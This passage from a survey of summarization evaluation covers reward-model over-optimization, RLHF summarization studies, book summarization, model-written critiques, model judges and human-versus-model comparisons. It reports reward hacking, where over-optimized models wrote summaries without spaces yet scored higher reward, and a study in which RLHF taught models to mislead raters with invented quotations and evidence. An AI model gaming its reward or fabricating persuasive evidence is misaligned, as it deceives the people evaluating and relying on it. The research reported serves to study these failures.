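Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes, the first of which is noise. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any gain in the score is real. This kind of noise slows improvement but never makes quality fall. They think quality falls mainly because optimization produces text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The gymnastics summary fits this explanation well.

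Their result on the KL penalty casts doubt on the usual reason for using one. The penalty stopped training earlier, but the gold score was no better than that from training without a penalty and stopping at the same KL divergence. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. Their formula supports collecting new choices in rounds, as OpenAI had done in 2020. Splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, should add β × d × log k to the gold score, if α and β stay the same in every round.

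All these experiments leave out the raters' own mistakes, such as favoring confident errors, because the gold model is right by definition.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

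The newest work concerns how many comparisons a given amount of optimization requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, σ the spread in quality and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't help without more comparisons, and even many more comparisons help only a little. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a range over which the square root of log M grows only from 2.5 to 3.6. The square root fitted the best achievable quality very well, but for the smallest reward model log M itself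 fitted almost equally well (an R² of 0.990 compared with 0.992). The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They have not yet tested the formula with human raters.

### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted OpenAI's 2020 paper, published four reviews of it. Two reviewers saw almost nothing new in the method, which came from the 2019 project, though one of them thought the results and dataset were important enough to compensate. That reviewer also wanted more comparisons with other summarizers, such as PEGASUS, and pointed out that few researchers could afford the computing. Another reviewer complained that the experiments left out the 2019 model.

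One reviewer doubted the case against ROUGE because nobody had tested whether training on it would give equally good summaries, which would make human feedback unnecessary. The best-of-N comparison addresses much of this objection, although OpenAI did not train a summarizer on ROUGE with reinforcement learning. The same reviewer asked whether collecting choices in batches was better than collecting them during training. The experiment can't show this because too many other things had changed. Two reviewers raised their scores after OpenAI replied, one from 2 to 6.

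A more important omission is a comparison with a supervised model trained on equally expensive data. Because of the cost, the researchers did not pay people to spend as many thousands of hours writing new summaries as they spent on comparisons. They also acknowledged that beating the Reddit references, which are often poor, does not mean matching a good human writer.

### The open replication

OpenAI had released a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but others found the training difficult to reproduce. Huang and colleagues succeeded in 2024 with Pythia, a family of openly available models. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the comparisons OpenAI had released, using four random seeds for each size. Their training set had 92,858 comparisons, while the original paper reported 64,832.

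GPT-3.5, rather than people, judged the summaries, with the order of each pair randomized. It preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter feedback model to the references nearly 80 percent of the time. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 70 percent because the judge was different, but the main pattern held, with larger models doing better and feedback models beating supervised ones at every summary length. The win rate also rose with length, so GPT-3.5 either favored longer summaries, as the raters did, or rated them higher because they contained more.

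The reward model's score is meaningful only at the token that marks the end of a summary, so a summary without this token got a fixed score of −1. This trained the models to finish their summaries within the length limit.

Two of the four runs with the smallest model over-optimized. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the references less than 20 percent of the time. One of these models wrote without spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". With β at 0.05, a KL divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward. Both runs still had a higher reward after the penalty than the successful runs, so they would have looked best to someone watching only the training curves.

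Even the largest reward model could score an ordinary summary too high. In one post, a mother woke the writer with a loud television, and the writer took revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat until the walls shook. A 1-billion-parameter feedback model's summary wrongly attributed the shaking walls to the mother and left out the revenge. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave this summary 1.33 points and the accurate reference 1.34.

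## Helping or replacing the rater: split texts, written critiques and model judges

A rater can read a Reddit post in a minute or two and then check a summary against it. OpenAI's raters needed more than 12 hours on average to read a novel, and over an hour more to summarize it. They could have summarized at most 2,000 books in the time they needed for about 100,000 judgments and summaries of short texts.

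### Summarizing a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided most of this reading by dividing the work. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize a book in stages:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, around 200 for an average book, and the model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 neighboring summaries into one text, and the model summarizes that text.
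3. The program and the model repeat the second step with the new summaries until only one is left, usually after four rounds in all.

The model also receives the summaries of earlier parts of the book so that it can identify the characters. The training was much like that of 2020, except that the raters also wrote the summaries the model first learned to imitate.

In the first round, raters read a passage from the book and compare summaries of it. In later rounds, they see only the joined summaries, and the researchers told them to judge a new summary against those alone. Each judgment therefore takes minutes, but a summary can be faithful to its input and still be wrong about the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage.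 A rater in the next round cannot detect this error.

Omissions build up in the same way. If an important point has an 80 percent chance of surviving each round, it has a 41 percent chance of surviving four. Some points are lost in the first round, such as small signs of resentment scattered over many chapters, each too minor to include in a passage's summary. Wu and colleagues considered letting raters and the model consult the original text in later rounds, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

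Judging the final summaries required people who had read the books. The evaluation used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5 percent of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 percent scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average they were much better. The models' summaries of whole books scored lower than their summaries at any single stage.

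The raters most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with other people's actions. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Another, by a model trained only on human-written summaries, introduced Laura, a woman with breast cancer, without explaining who she was. The models also added things they had learned in pretraining. A summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the original trilogy. Only someone who had read the prequel could be sure this was an error.

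Training on the later rounds was difficult. Models trained only on the first two rounds, which used the opening part of each book, did about as well on whole books as models trained on all rounds. Wu and colleagues did not find the cause, but one of their suggestions is that the comparisons were noisier, since raters agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

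The project also tested something the 2020 experiment had not, which was whether feedback is more useful than an equal number of good human-written summaries. The same trained raters wrote summaries of single passages and compared pairs of summaries, and the data was used to train models with 6 billion parameters. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it was clearly better than a model trained on 20,000 written summaries. A written summary took about 6.5 minutes including reading, while a comparison took about 1.8 minutes because raters judged several pairs per passage. The better model therefore needed roughly 1,400 hours of human work, and the model trained on 20,000 written summaries needed nearly 2,200.

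Another way to test a book summary is to have a program answer questions about the book from the summary alone. Wu and colleagues got competitive results on a benchmark of such questions. But when they gave the largest GPT-3 model the questions without any summary, it beat nearly all published systems, presumably because it had learned about these books in pretraining. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence of a good summary when the book is well known.

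### Critiques written by a model

Splitting the text makes each judgment easier. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, instead left the text whole and gave raters a model-written list of possible faults. They trained large models to write summaries that answer a question about a text, and to critique such summaries. In one example, the question was about a story's setting, and the summary described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the kingdom is in a video game, *Minecraft*.

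The main experiment used passages of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens and three kinds of summary: one by the model, an honest one by a person, and one in which the same person deliberately hid a flaw. Raters listed as many faults as they could find. Half the raters also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. No rater saw the same passage twice.

Raters with critiques listed about 50 percent more faults. They found something wrong with 78 percent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 percent for raters without help. They also gave these summaries a lower average score, 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6. Most of the model's critiques concerned missing content, which raters easily overlook. The largest increase was in minor faults, but raters also found a larger number of serious ones.

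A longer list of faults could just mean that raters accepted bad critiques. The hidden flaws provide a check, because the people who planted them knew what was wrong. Raters found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with critiques and 27 percent of the time without. The people who planted the flaws also judged the other faults that raters listed, and accepted 71 percent of those found with critiques and 73 percent of those found without. In Subbiah and colleagues' later study of short stories, GPT-4's lists of possible errors had a larger drawback, since raters who read them also rejected many faithful summaries. Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their model on critiques by the same group of raters. Their model's critiques were still less helpful than critiques written by people.

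Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. One possible reason is that a model can detect a bad summary without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues tested this by having the model write two summaries and comparing two ways of choosing between them. In the first, they kept the summary the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged how serious each critique was, and the researchers kept the summary with the milder critique. If the model could explain every flaw it detected, the second method should work at least as well as the first. It worked less well, and the gap was about the same for small and large models.

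The gap could exist without hidden knowledge about flaws. The model may have learned to recognize particular raters' styles and learned that some of those raters wrote worse summaries, which would help it choose but give it nothing to put in a critique. Results varied across simpler tasks with known answers, and for adding six-digit numbers, critiques worked better than the model's own estimate.

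### When training rewards approval

Saunders and colleagues' models had learned only by imitation, so their training had not rewarded flaws that were hard to see. Preference training can do this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on questions about long passages, a task close to summarization but with known answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

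The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose an answer and argued for it. The researchers first trained it to imitate human arguments, then trained it further with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read all of it.

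| Reward model | Raters' error rate before | After | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Trained on general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Raters approved the models' answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often after the training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. After training with the first reward model, raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they had not become careless. The people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, so removing time pressure from the training data was not enough to prevent the problem.

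Wen and colleagues also read the arguments and found that, before the training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures in the billions, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of predicted approval, wrong answers misled people far less often.

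The experiment used small models and asked raters to judge an argument for one answer, which leaves more room for persuasion than a summary does. It still goes further than Hosking and colleagues' finding about assertive wording, because it compares the same model before and after training. If raters can't read the source properly, training may raise their approval without improving the answers.

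### How a model judge works

A model judge can read the whole source every time. In the simplest version, the prompt contains the article, the summary and a definition of the quality to be judged. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, tried three kinds of prompt. In the first, the model had to give a one-sentence reason and then a score from 1 to 5. In the second, it had to pick the letter of one of five descriptions, which ranged from a summary that is totally irrelevant to one in which everything is relevant. In the third, it had to choose the better of two summaries or call a tie.

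Researchers evaluate a judge as they evaluate ROUGE, by correlating its scores with human ratings. Shen and colleagues used the SummEval experts' ratings of 1,200 summaries by 12 abstractive systems. These are summary-level Spearman correlations, with both judges giving a reason before the score:

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
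| BERTScore | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

(BARTScore is the probability that BART gives the summary after reading the article. This version had extra training on CNN/DailyMail.)

Both judges were much better than ROUGE on every quality, without using a reference summary. ChatGPT scored 100 summaries in about two minutes for about two dollars, while a person would need about ten hours. But ChatGPT's lead over the fine-tuned BARTScore was small, and it did worse on two of the four qualities.

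The reasons ChatGPT gave for its scores were sometimes about the wrong quality. For example, it lowered a summary's consistency score for repetition, or its fluency score for missing details. The SummEval crowd workers had made similar mistakes.

Shen and colleagues also checked how often ChatGPT and the experts agreed on which of two systems was better. Averaged over the four qualities, ChatGPT agreed with the experts on 89 percent of the 66 possible pairs, and ROUGE-1 agreed with them on 68 percent. On the 11 pairs that the experts had rated closest, ChatGPT's agreement fell to 64 percent. ROUGE-1 got 34 percent on these pairs, about what random guessing would get when ties are possible. GPT-4 did no better than ChatGPT on either set.

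### Less reliable on better summaries

The same study found that judges became less reliable as summaries improved. For each of the 12 systems, Shen and colleagues calculated the average expert rating and the correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores for that system's 100 summaries. They then correlated these two numbers across systems. For a judge equally reliable on good and bad systems, the result would be about 0. The correlation was −0.96 for GPT-4 on relevance, −0.84 for GPT-4 on fluency, and −0.81 for ChatGPT on consistency.

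The ratings themselves may explain part of this pattern. If experts give nearly all of a system's summaries 5 out of 5, the few remaining differences are mostly noise, and no judge could predict them well. This explanation is plausible for consistency and fluency, where the best systems averaged about 4.9, but it explains less of the result for relevance, where even the best systems averaged about 4.3. ROUGE-1 also had negative values for these qualities, though with only 12 systems they were not statistically significant.

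A model judge's overall correlation with human ratings is a poor measure of how well it can separate good summaries from slightly better ones. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the judge's scores from two different prompts and asking people to evaluate the summaries when the scores disagree. For ChatGPT, agreement between the prompts was associated with agreement with experts on consistency, but not on relevance.

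### Position, length and a judge's own writing

The order of two summaries can influence which one a model judge prefers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models compare summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles, then swapped the order. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58 percent and Llama 2 in 89 percent. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and average the answers. This treats both summaries equally, but if a judge always picks the first one, the two scores are the same and don't show which summary is better.

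Model judges may also favor longer summaries, as GPT-3.5 perhaps did in Huang and colleagues' replication of the 2020 experiment. Researchers in the book project told raters to judge how well a summary used its length, and length then had little effect on the ratings. A model judge's prompt could include the same instruction.

Panickssery and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether model judges favor their own writing. They had no human ratings of the summaries, so a model that preferred its own could have been right. To address this, they had two models judge the same pairs. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average preference of 0.7 over GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 over GPT-4's. These figures add up to 1.3, whereas those from unbiased judges who agreed about quality would add up to 1. The real sums were above 1 for every pair of models.

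The bias seems to be connected to a model's ability to recognize its own writing. When asked which texts it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90 percent, and the better they became at recognizing their own summaries, the more they preferred them. The researchers also labeled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. On XSum, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labeled as their own, but on CNN/DailyMail the swap made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues regard these results as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

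A comparison of current summarizers should therefore not rely on one of them as the judge. The bias could also affect training, since a model trained on its own judgments would earn rewards for writing like itself.

### Long sources

A judge can take in a long document and still miss a passage in the middle. In *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs*, Wu, Iso and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 only selected sentences from the source. One method used ROUGE to pick the sentences that shared the most words with the summary. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings for the whole text and for the best selection method.

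| Source texts | Quality | Whole text | Selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Consistency | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Scientific papers | Relevance | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Government reports | Consistency | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Government reports | Relevance | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Biomedical papers | Faithfulness | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| SQuALITY stories | Faithfulness | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Selections of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens usually worked best and made judging cheaper. The table probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the best of many methods and lengths after seeing the results, and the last two rows are based on 40 summaries each. The government reports averaged over 8,500 tokens, while GPT-4 could take only about 8,000, so the "whole text" condition often left out the end.

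Selecting source sentences by their similarity to the summary makes sense for checking facts, because these sentences are the most likely to support or contradict it. It is riskier for judging relevance, because if the summary leaves out a report's main finding, the sentences about that finding share few words with the summary and the judge may never see them.

### Checking one claim at a time

A claim-level checker splits the summary into claims, compares each with the source, and combines the answers, instead of scoring the whole summary at once. Suppose the source reads, "The bank sued the insurer over unpaid claims. The trial begins in May. The bank's chairman resigned on Monday," and the summary reads, "The bank sued the insurer over unpaid claims and expects to win at the trial in May."

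| Claim | Supported by the source? |
|---|---|
| The bank sued the insurer. | Yes |
| The lawsuit is over unpaid claims. | Yes |
| The trial is in May. | Yes |
| The bank expects to win. | No |

Three of the four claims, or 75 percent, are supported. The summary fails the strict definition of faithfulness because the last claim is unsupported. The result also shows exactly which words to look at, unlike a score of 3 out of 5.

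Checkers differ in how they test a claim. Some calculate an entailment score for each claim. QAGS, an early checker described in *Averaging Bias*, generates questions from the summary and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. Newer checkers often use a language model to judge the claim directly. All of them depend on how the text is split. For example, if a summary falsely states that the chairman resigned because the bank sued the insurer, a careless split gives "The chairman resigned" and "The bank sued the insurer". Both are true, so the checker misses the false claim that one caused the other.

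Even a perfect checker measures only support:

support = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

This formula doesn't measure what the summary leaves out. If the writer deletes the claim about winning, the example scores 100 percent, even though it omits the chairman's resignation. "The trial begins in May" would also score 100 percent by itself. This is why the model that Pham and colleagues rewarded for supported sentences learned to write very short answers. To measure omission, someone has to list the important facts and check which ones the summary contains, as Bhandari and colleagues did with facts from the reference summary.

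### How good the checkers are now

Researchers test checkers on faithfulness benchmarks, which are collections of sources and summaries with human labels. Many of these benchmarks combine older datasets and reduce different kinds of ratings to a single label, faithful or unfaithful. A checker ranks high if it agrees with the labels, even where they are wrong. Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators often agreed with two models rather than the labels.

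According to *Averaging Bias*, if raters forgave one bad sentence in a mostly good summary, a checker could rank higher by accepting such summaries too, and the standard comparisons might not reveal this. In a simulation on AggreFact-CNN, 60 percent of the labels came from a lenient rule that accepts a summary if at least half its sentences are faithful. Even with perfect sentence judgments, the labels' correlation with the average sentence score was only 0.03 higher than with the strict minimum. The small differences on real news summaries therefore don't rule out considerable leniency.

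The same study labeled sentences by hand to avoid relying on the old labels. On these sentences, the largest judge, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, was the most accurate. It was wrong 10 to 14 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark. All five judges were small by 2026 standards, and the researchers think stronger models may be more reliable.

Small error rates add up in long summaries. If a checker wrongly rejects 10 percent of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 27 percent of faithful three-sentence summaries, 57 percent of eight-sentence ones and over 98 percent of 40-sentence ones. For summaries that long, the share of supported sentences is more useful than a verdict on the whole summary, and a person can check the rejected sentences.

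A judge's accuracy can also depend on the examples its prompt was written for. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested two recent models as judges of whether generated text was faithful to its input data. The researchers labeled 540 texts by hand and repeatedly revised the prompt until one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, matched the labels more closely. They scored the match using a version of kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. DeepSeek reached 0.56 on these texts but only 0.35 on 108 new ones. The other model, Kimi, got 0.71 on both sets with the same prompt. The new set is small, but the drop is large enough to show why researchers should test a judge on texts they didn't use to write its prompt.

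By late 2026, a good model judge can check single sentences against short sources well enough to find errors that people missed, but its verdicts still need spot checks. *LLM-ReSum* found that single judges are less reliable on long documents, and there is much less evidence for whole books. The government reports in the study of selected sentences were about 8,500 tokens long, while the novels in the OpenAI project averaged over 100,000 words. Testing a judge at that length requires people who know the book. Reading alone took more than 900 hours for the 40 books from 2020, each of which had two readers.

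## How current models compare with human writers

Researchers disagree about whether language models now summarize better than people. Zhang and colleagues found a GPT-3 model's news summaries on par with those of freelance writers. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, later reported that raters preferred model summaries to human ones on all five tasks they tried. In 2026, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reported the opposite for much stronger models, while another study found human summaries of conversations worse than those of even a very small model. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who wrote the human summaries.

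### Fifty texts per task

Pu and colleagues tested summaries of single news articles, groups of articles, dialogue and computer code, as well as Chinese summaries of English articles. For each task they collected 50 texts newer than the models' training data. Each text had a human reference summary and summaries by text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one or two smaller fine-tuned models. Two graduate students compared every pair of summaries of each text. The three large models beat both the references and the fine-tuned models on every task. Agreement between the students was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56.

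Other annotators counted sentence-level errors of fact in the references and in GPT-4's summaries.

| Task | Errors, GPT-4 | Errors, references | Share of reference errors that were extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 13 | 62% |
| Groups of news articles | 5 | 62 | 73% |
| English to Chinese | 16 | 15 | 33% |
| Dialogue | 5 | 15 | 53% |
| Computer code | 9 | 46 | 89% |

The reference summaries had 151 errors in total and GPT-4's had 43. But going by the published percentages, about 107 of the references' errors were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the source, compared with about 17 of GPT-4's. Under the annotators' definition, these additions were errors even if they were true. The difference was much smaller for errors that misstated the source, at roughly 44 to 26.

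Pu and colleagues collected their references in the same way as older datasets instead of hiring people to write them, so the references for single articles came from the Daily Mail's website. For the Chinese task, they ran these references through Google Translate and had a graduate student correct the result. In earlier work, raters preferred three sentences copied from the article to CNN/DailyMail references, so beating such references does not show that a model writes better than a capable person.

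The claim in the title depends less on the references than it might seem. Pu and colleagues found that about 70 percent of 100 recent summarization papers mainly proposed a new method and tested it on standard datasets, and they argued that this kind of work was no longer needed. Their argument requires only that general models beat specially trained ones, which they did. Pu and colleagues still saw a need for better datasets and evaluation.

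### Human references ahead in 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared references from five datasets with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5. The researchers ran the models between March and May 2026. For each of 1,820 source texts, three raters saw the reference and the five model summaries in random order, without knowing which was which. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked all six.

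Raters ranked the human-written reference above a given model's summary 66 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The references led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude led by 0.13 to 0.25 points on coherence. The references therefore won often, but usually by a small margin. The researchers think earlier studies favored models because those studies asked only for an overall preference, which lets fluent writing hide missing content. This can't be the whole explanation, because the references also won the overall ranking in the researchers' own study.

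The researchers used 120 of the texts to check whether different prompts would change the result. The table shows how often the references won on each quality, averaged over the five models.

| Prompt | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence instruction | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| Detailed instructions (main study) | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
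| Detailed, listing the main claims first | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| Detailed, then correcting a draft | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

Better prompts reduced the human advantage in content by up to ten percentage points but did not remove it. The models' output limit stayed at 1,024 tokens throughout. The raters' instructions covered cut-off summaries, so the limit may have hurt some models, but the study doesn't report how many summaries were cut off.

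The effect of the choice of raters is harder to test. The study used only raters whose scores were close to an expert's, so its results may reflect experts' taste more than ordinary readers'. Like the human raters, the five models preferred the references when they judged one another's summaries, choosing them in 70 to 95 percent of pairings. Model judges have their own biases, but a bias toward model writing would have made them choose the references less often.

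It is also unclear how thoroughly raters could check the longest texts. The excerpts from Chinese novels in one dataset average about 52,000 tokens. With three raters for each of 300 excerpts, the study needed 900 readings, but it does not report how long raters spent on them.

### Who wrote the references

| Dataset | Source texts | References |
|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Long excerpts from Chinese web novels | Plot summaries that experts put together from model-written chapter synopses |
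| SciNews | Scientific papers | News articles by the papers' authors or their institutions |
| DiverseSumm | Sets of ten news articles about one event | Questions and answers generated with GPT-3.5 and checked by people |
| VISTA | Videos of conference talks | The abstracts of the papers presented |
| EurLexSum | EU legal acts in 24 languages | The EU's official summaries |

Only some of these references are human summaries in the ordinary sense. For the novels in *CNNSum*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) had several commercial language models write a synopsis of each chapter. Their 23 annotators picked out the main events and rewrote them in their own words. If two synopses conflicted, the annotators had a model find the passage and corrected the mistake by hand, so an error that caused no conflict could easily have survived.

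In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) built DiverseSumm by using GPT-3.5 to generate questions that the articles answer differently and to extract the answers, which people then checked. They did not produce written summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describes the dataset as combining the articles into one coherent summary but does not explain how it made a summary from the questions and answers, so its result on this dataset is hard to interpret.

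The other references come from people who knew the material unusually well. In *SciNews*, researchers or their institutions contribute the news articles and editors revise them, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024). *What Is That Talk About?* (2025) explains that the papers' authors supplied both the abstracts and the videos for VISTA. They had done the research, while the model has only a talk of about seven minutes. EurLexSum pairs each legal act with a human-written summary in the same language, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) reports that the number of pairs ranges from 391 in Irish to 1,505 in French.

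As a partial check on the quality of the references, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset, following the same detailed instructions as the models. The workers could use reference works but no AI tools, and had up to two hours per text. They outscored the models by 0.39 to 0.51 points for informativeness and 0.32 to 0.45 for faithfulness. On every dataset, their lead was larger than that of the original references on the same texts, so the references' unusual origins can't explain the whole human advantage.

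The researchers think the lead grew because the original references may have been in the models' training data, while the new ones could not have been. A simpler possible explanation is that the new writers followed the instructions that defined the task, while most of the original authors were writing for another purpose. It is also unclear whether the writers had enough time for the novels. According to the prompt, a source may exceed 100,000 Chinese characters, and finishing that in two hours would require reading over 830 characters a minute, with no time left to write.

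### When a true statement counts as an error

The same study argues that the usual way of checking facts is unfair to human writers. A checker that has only the source counts every addition as an error, even true background information. For example, one paper in SciNews is about measuring cybersickness (motion sickness from virtual reality) through brain activity. The news article about it opens by telling readers who have felt nauseous in a virtual world that they are hardly alone. This helps a general reader, but a strict checker would reject it unless the paper also reported how common the problem is.

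To test the argument, the researchers used four programs that check individual claims. When the programs could use both the source and the web, the references had a higher share of supported claims than the models' summaries on every dataset, with average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. When they could use only the source, the references' score on SciNews fell to 0.69, below the models' average of 0.74, but the references still led by about 0.06 on the other four datasets.

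The argument therefore explains the result on SciNews, where the models were also encouraged to explain technical terms, but it isn't needed to explain the results on the other datasets. It may matter more for the study by Pu and colleagues, where most of the errors in the references were additions, though we don't know how many of those additions were true.

Checking summaries against the web may favor the human references. The SciNews articles and the EU's summaries are online, so a program that searches for a claim from one of them may find the reference itself and count it as evidence. The study does not mention excluding these pages. Such matches could explain some of the references' recovery on SciNews. The references' lead on the other four datasets, when checked against the source alone, is therefore better evidence that the human summaries were more accurate.

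### Conversations with very short references

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 1,800 conversations from 13 existing datasets and asked 28 models from 2024 and 2025 to summarize them. They then measured three things:

- completeness: the share of the conversation's key facts that the summary contains
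- conciseness: the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact
- faithfulness: the share of the summary's claims that the conversation supports

GPT-5 scored 82, 81 and 96 percent on these measures, while the human references scored 39, 65 and 82 percent. Even GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, beat the references on all three.

The references were often too short to be complete. The table compares their average length with the number of tokens needed just to list the key facts.

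| Conversations | Reference (tokens) | List of key facts (tokens) | Completeness, reference | Completeness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media interviews | 47 | 265 | 18% | 70% |
| Meetings | 113 | 393 | 15% | 81% |
| Customer service | 56 | 135 | 32% | 91% |
| Daily life | 38 | 103 | 39% | 82% |
| Screenplays | 415 | 319 | 49% | 75% |
| Medical consultations | 333 | 253 | 82% | 91% |

No writer could fit 265 tokens of facts about an interview into a 47-token summary. The reference summaries did much better on medical consultations, where they were long enough. GPT-5 had no length limit, since its prompt was only "Summarize the above conversation." The screenplay references were also long but still missed half the key facts, so length does not fully explain the omissions.

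Gemini 3 Pro also selected most of the key facts. It proposed a list and then reviewed it, and human experts checked only the facts it rejected. They restored 1,659 of these, which make up 6 percent of the final list. No person judged whether the other 94 percent were important. For a radio report from a plane flying through Hurricane Gustav, one key fact is that the plane has four engines. A good human writer might well leave this out and lose points for completeness. Two other judge models ranked the summarizers similarly, but they used the same key facts.

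The difference in faithfulness is harder to dismiss, because a short summary can be as accurate as a long one. The checker found no support in the conversation for nearly one in five claims in the references, compared with one in 28 of GPT-5's. Some of the unsupported claims may be true background information, since the checker had only the conversation to compare them with. The checker also makes mistakes. Its balanced accuracy against human labels (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was 87 percent.

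The two 2026 studies can both be right, because they use "human summary" to mean different things. A model can easily include more than a two-sentence description of an interview and still include less of what matters than the official summary of a law. Progress in the models doesn't explain the conflict, since GPT-5 did better than its human references and the newer GPT-5.4 did worse than the ones it was compared with. In a fairer test, paid writers would summarize the same conversations as the models, with the same instructions, and people would choose the key facts.

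### Medical consultations

Errors in conversation summaries matter most when the conversation is a medical consultation. In summaries of 300 consultations, GPT-5 included 91 percent of the key facts, compared with 82 percent for the human references. The consultations supported 96.5 percent of GPT-5's claims and 85 percent of the claims in the human references. Each consultation had an average of 21 key facts, of which GPT-5 left out about two. An omission could matter to the next doctor, since typical key facts are that a patient's cough has not improved or that the patient has no pain when urinating.

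The human score for faithfulness may be too low here, because a doctor's note can record things that nobody said aloud. All the conversations were role-played or simulated, some based on real clinical notes. The figures show how well models summarize a fairly orderly conversation between two people, but they don't establish that the summaries are safe to use in a hospital.

### Findings stated too broadly

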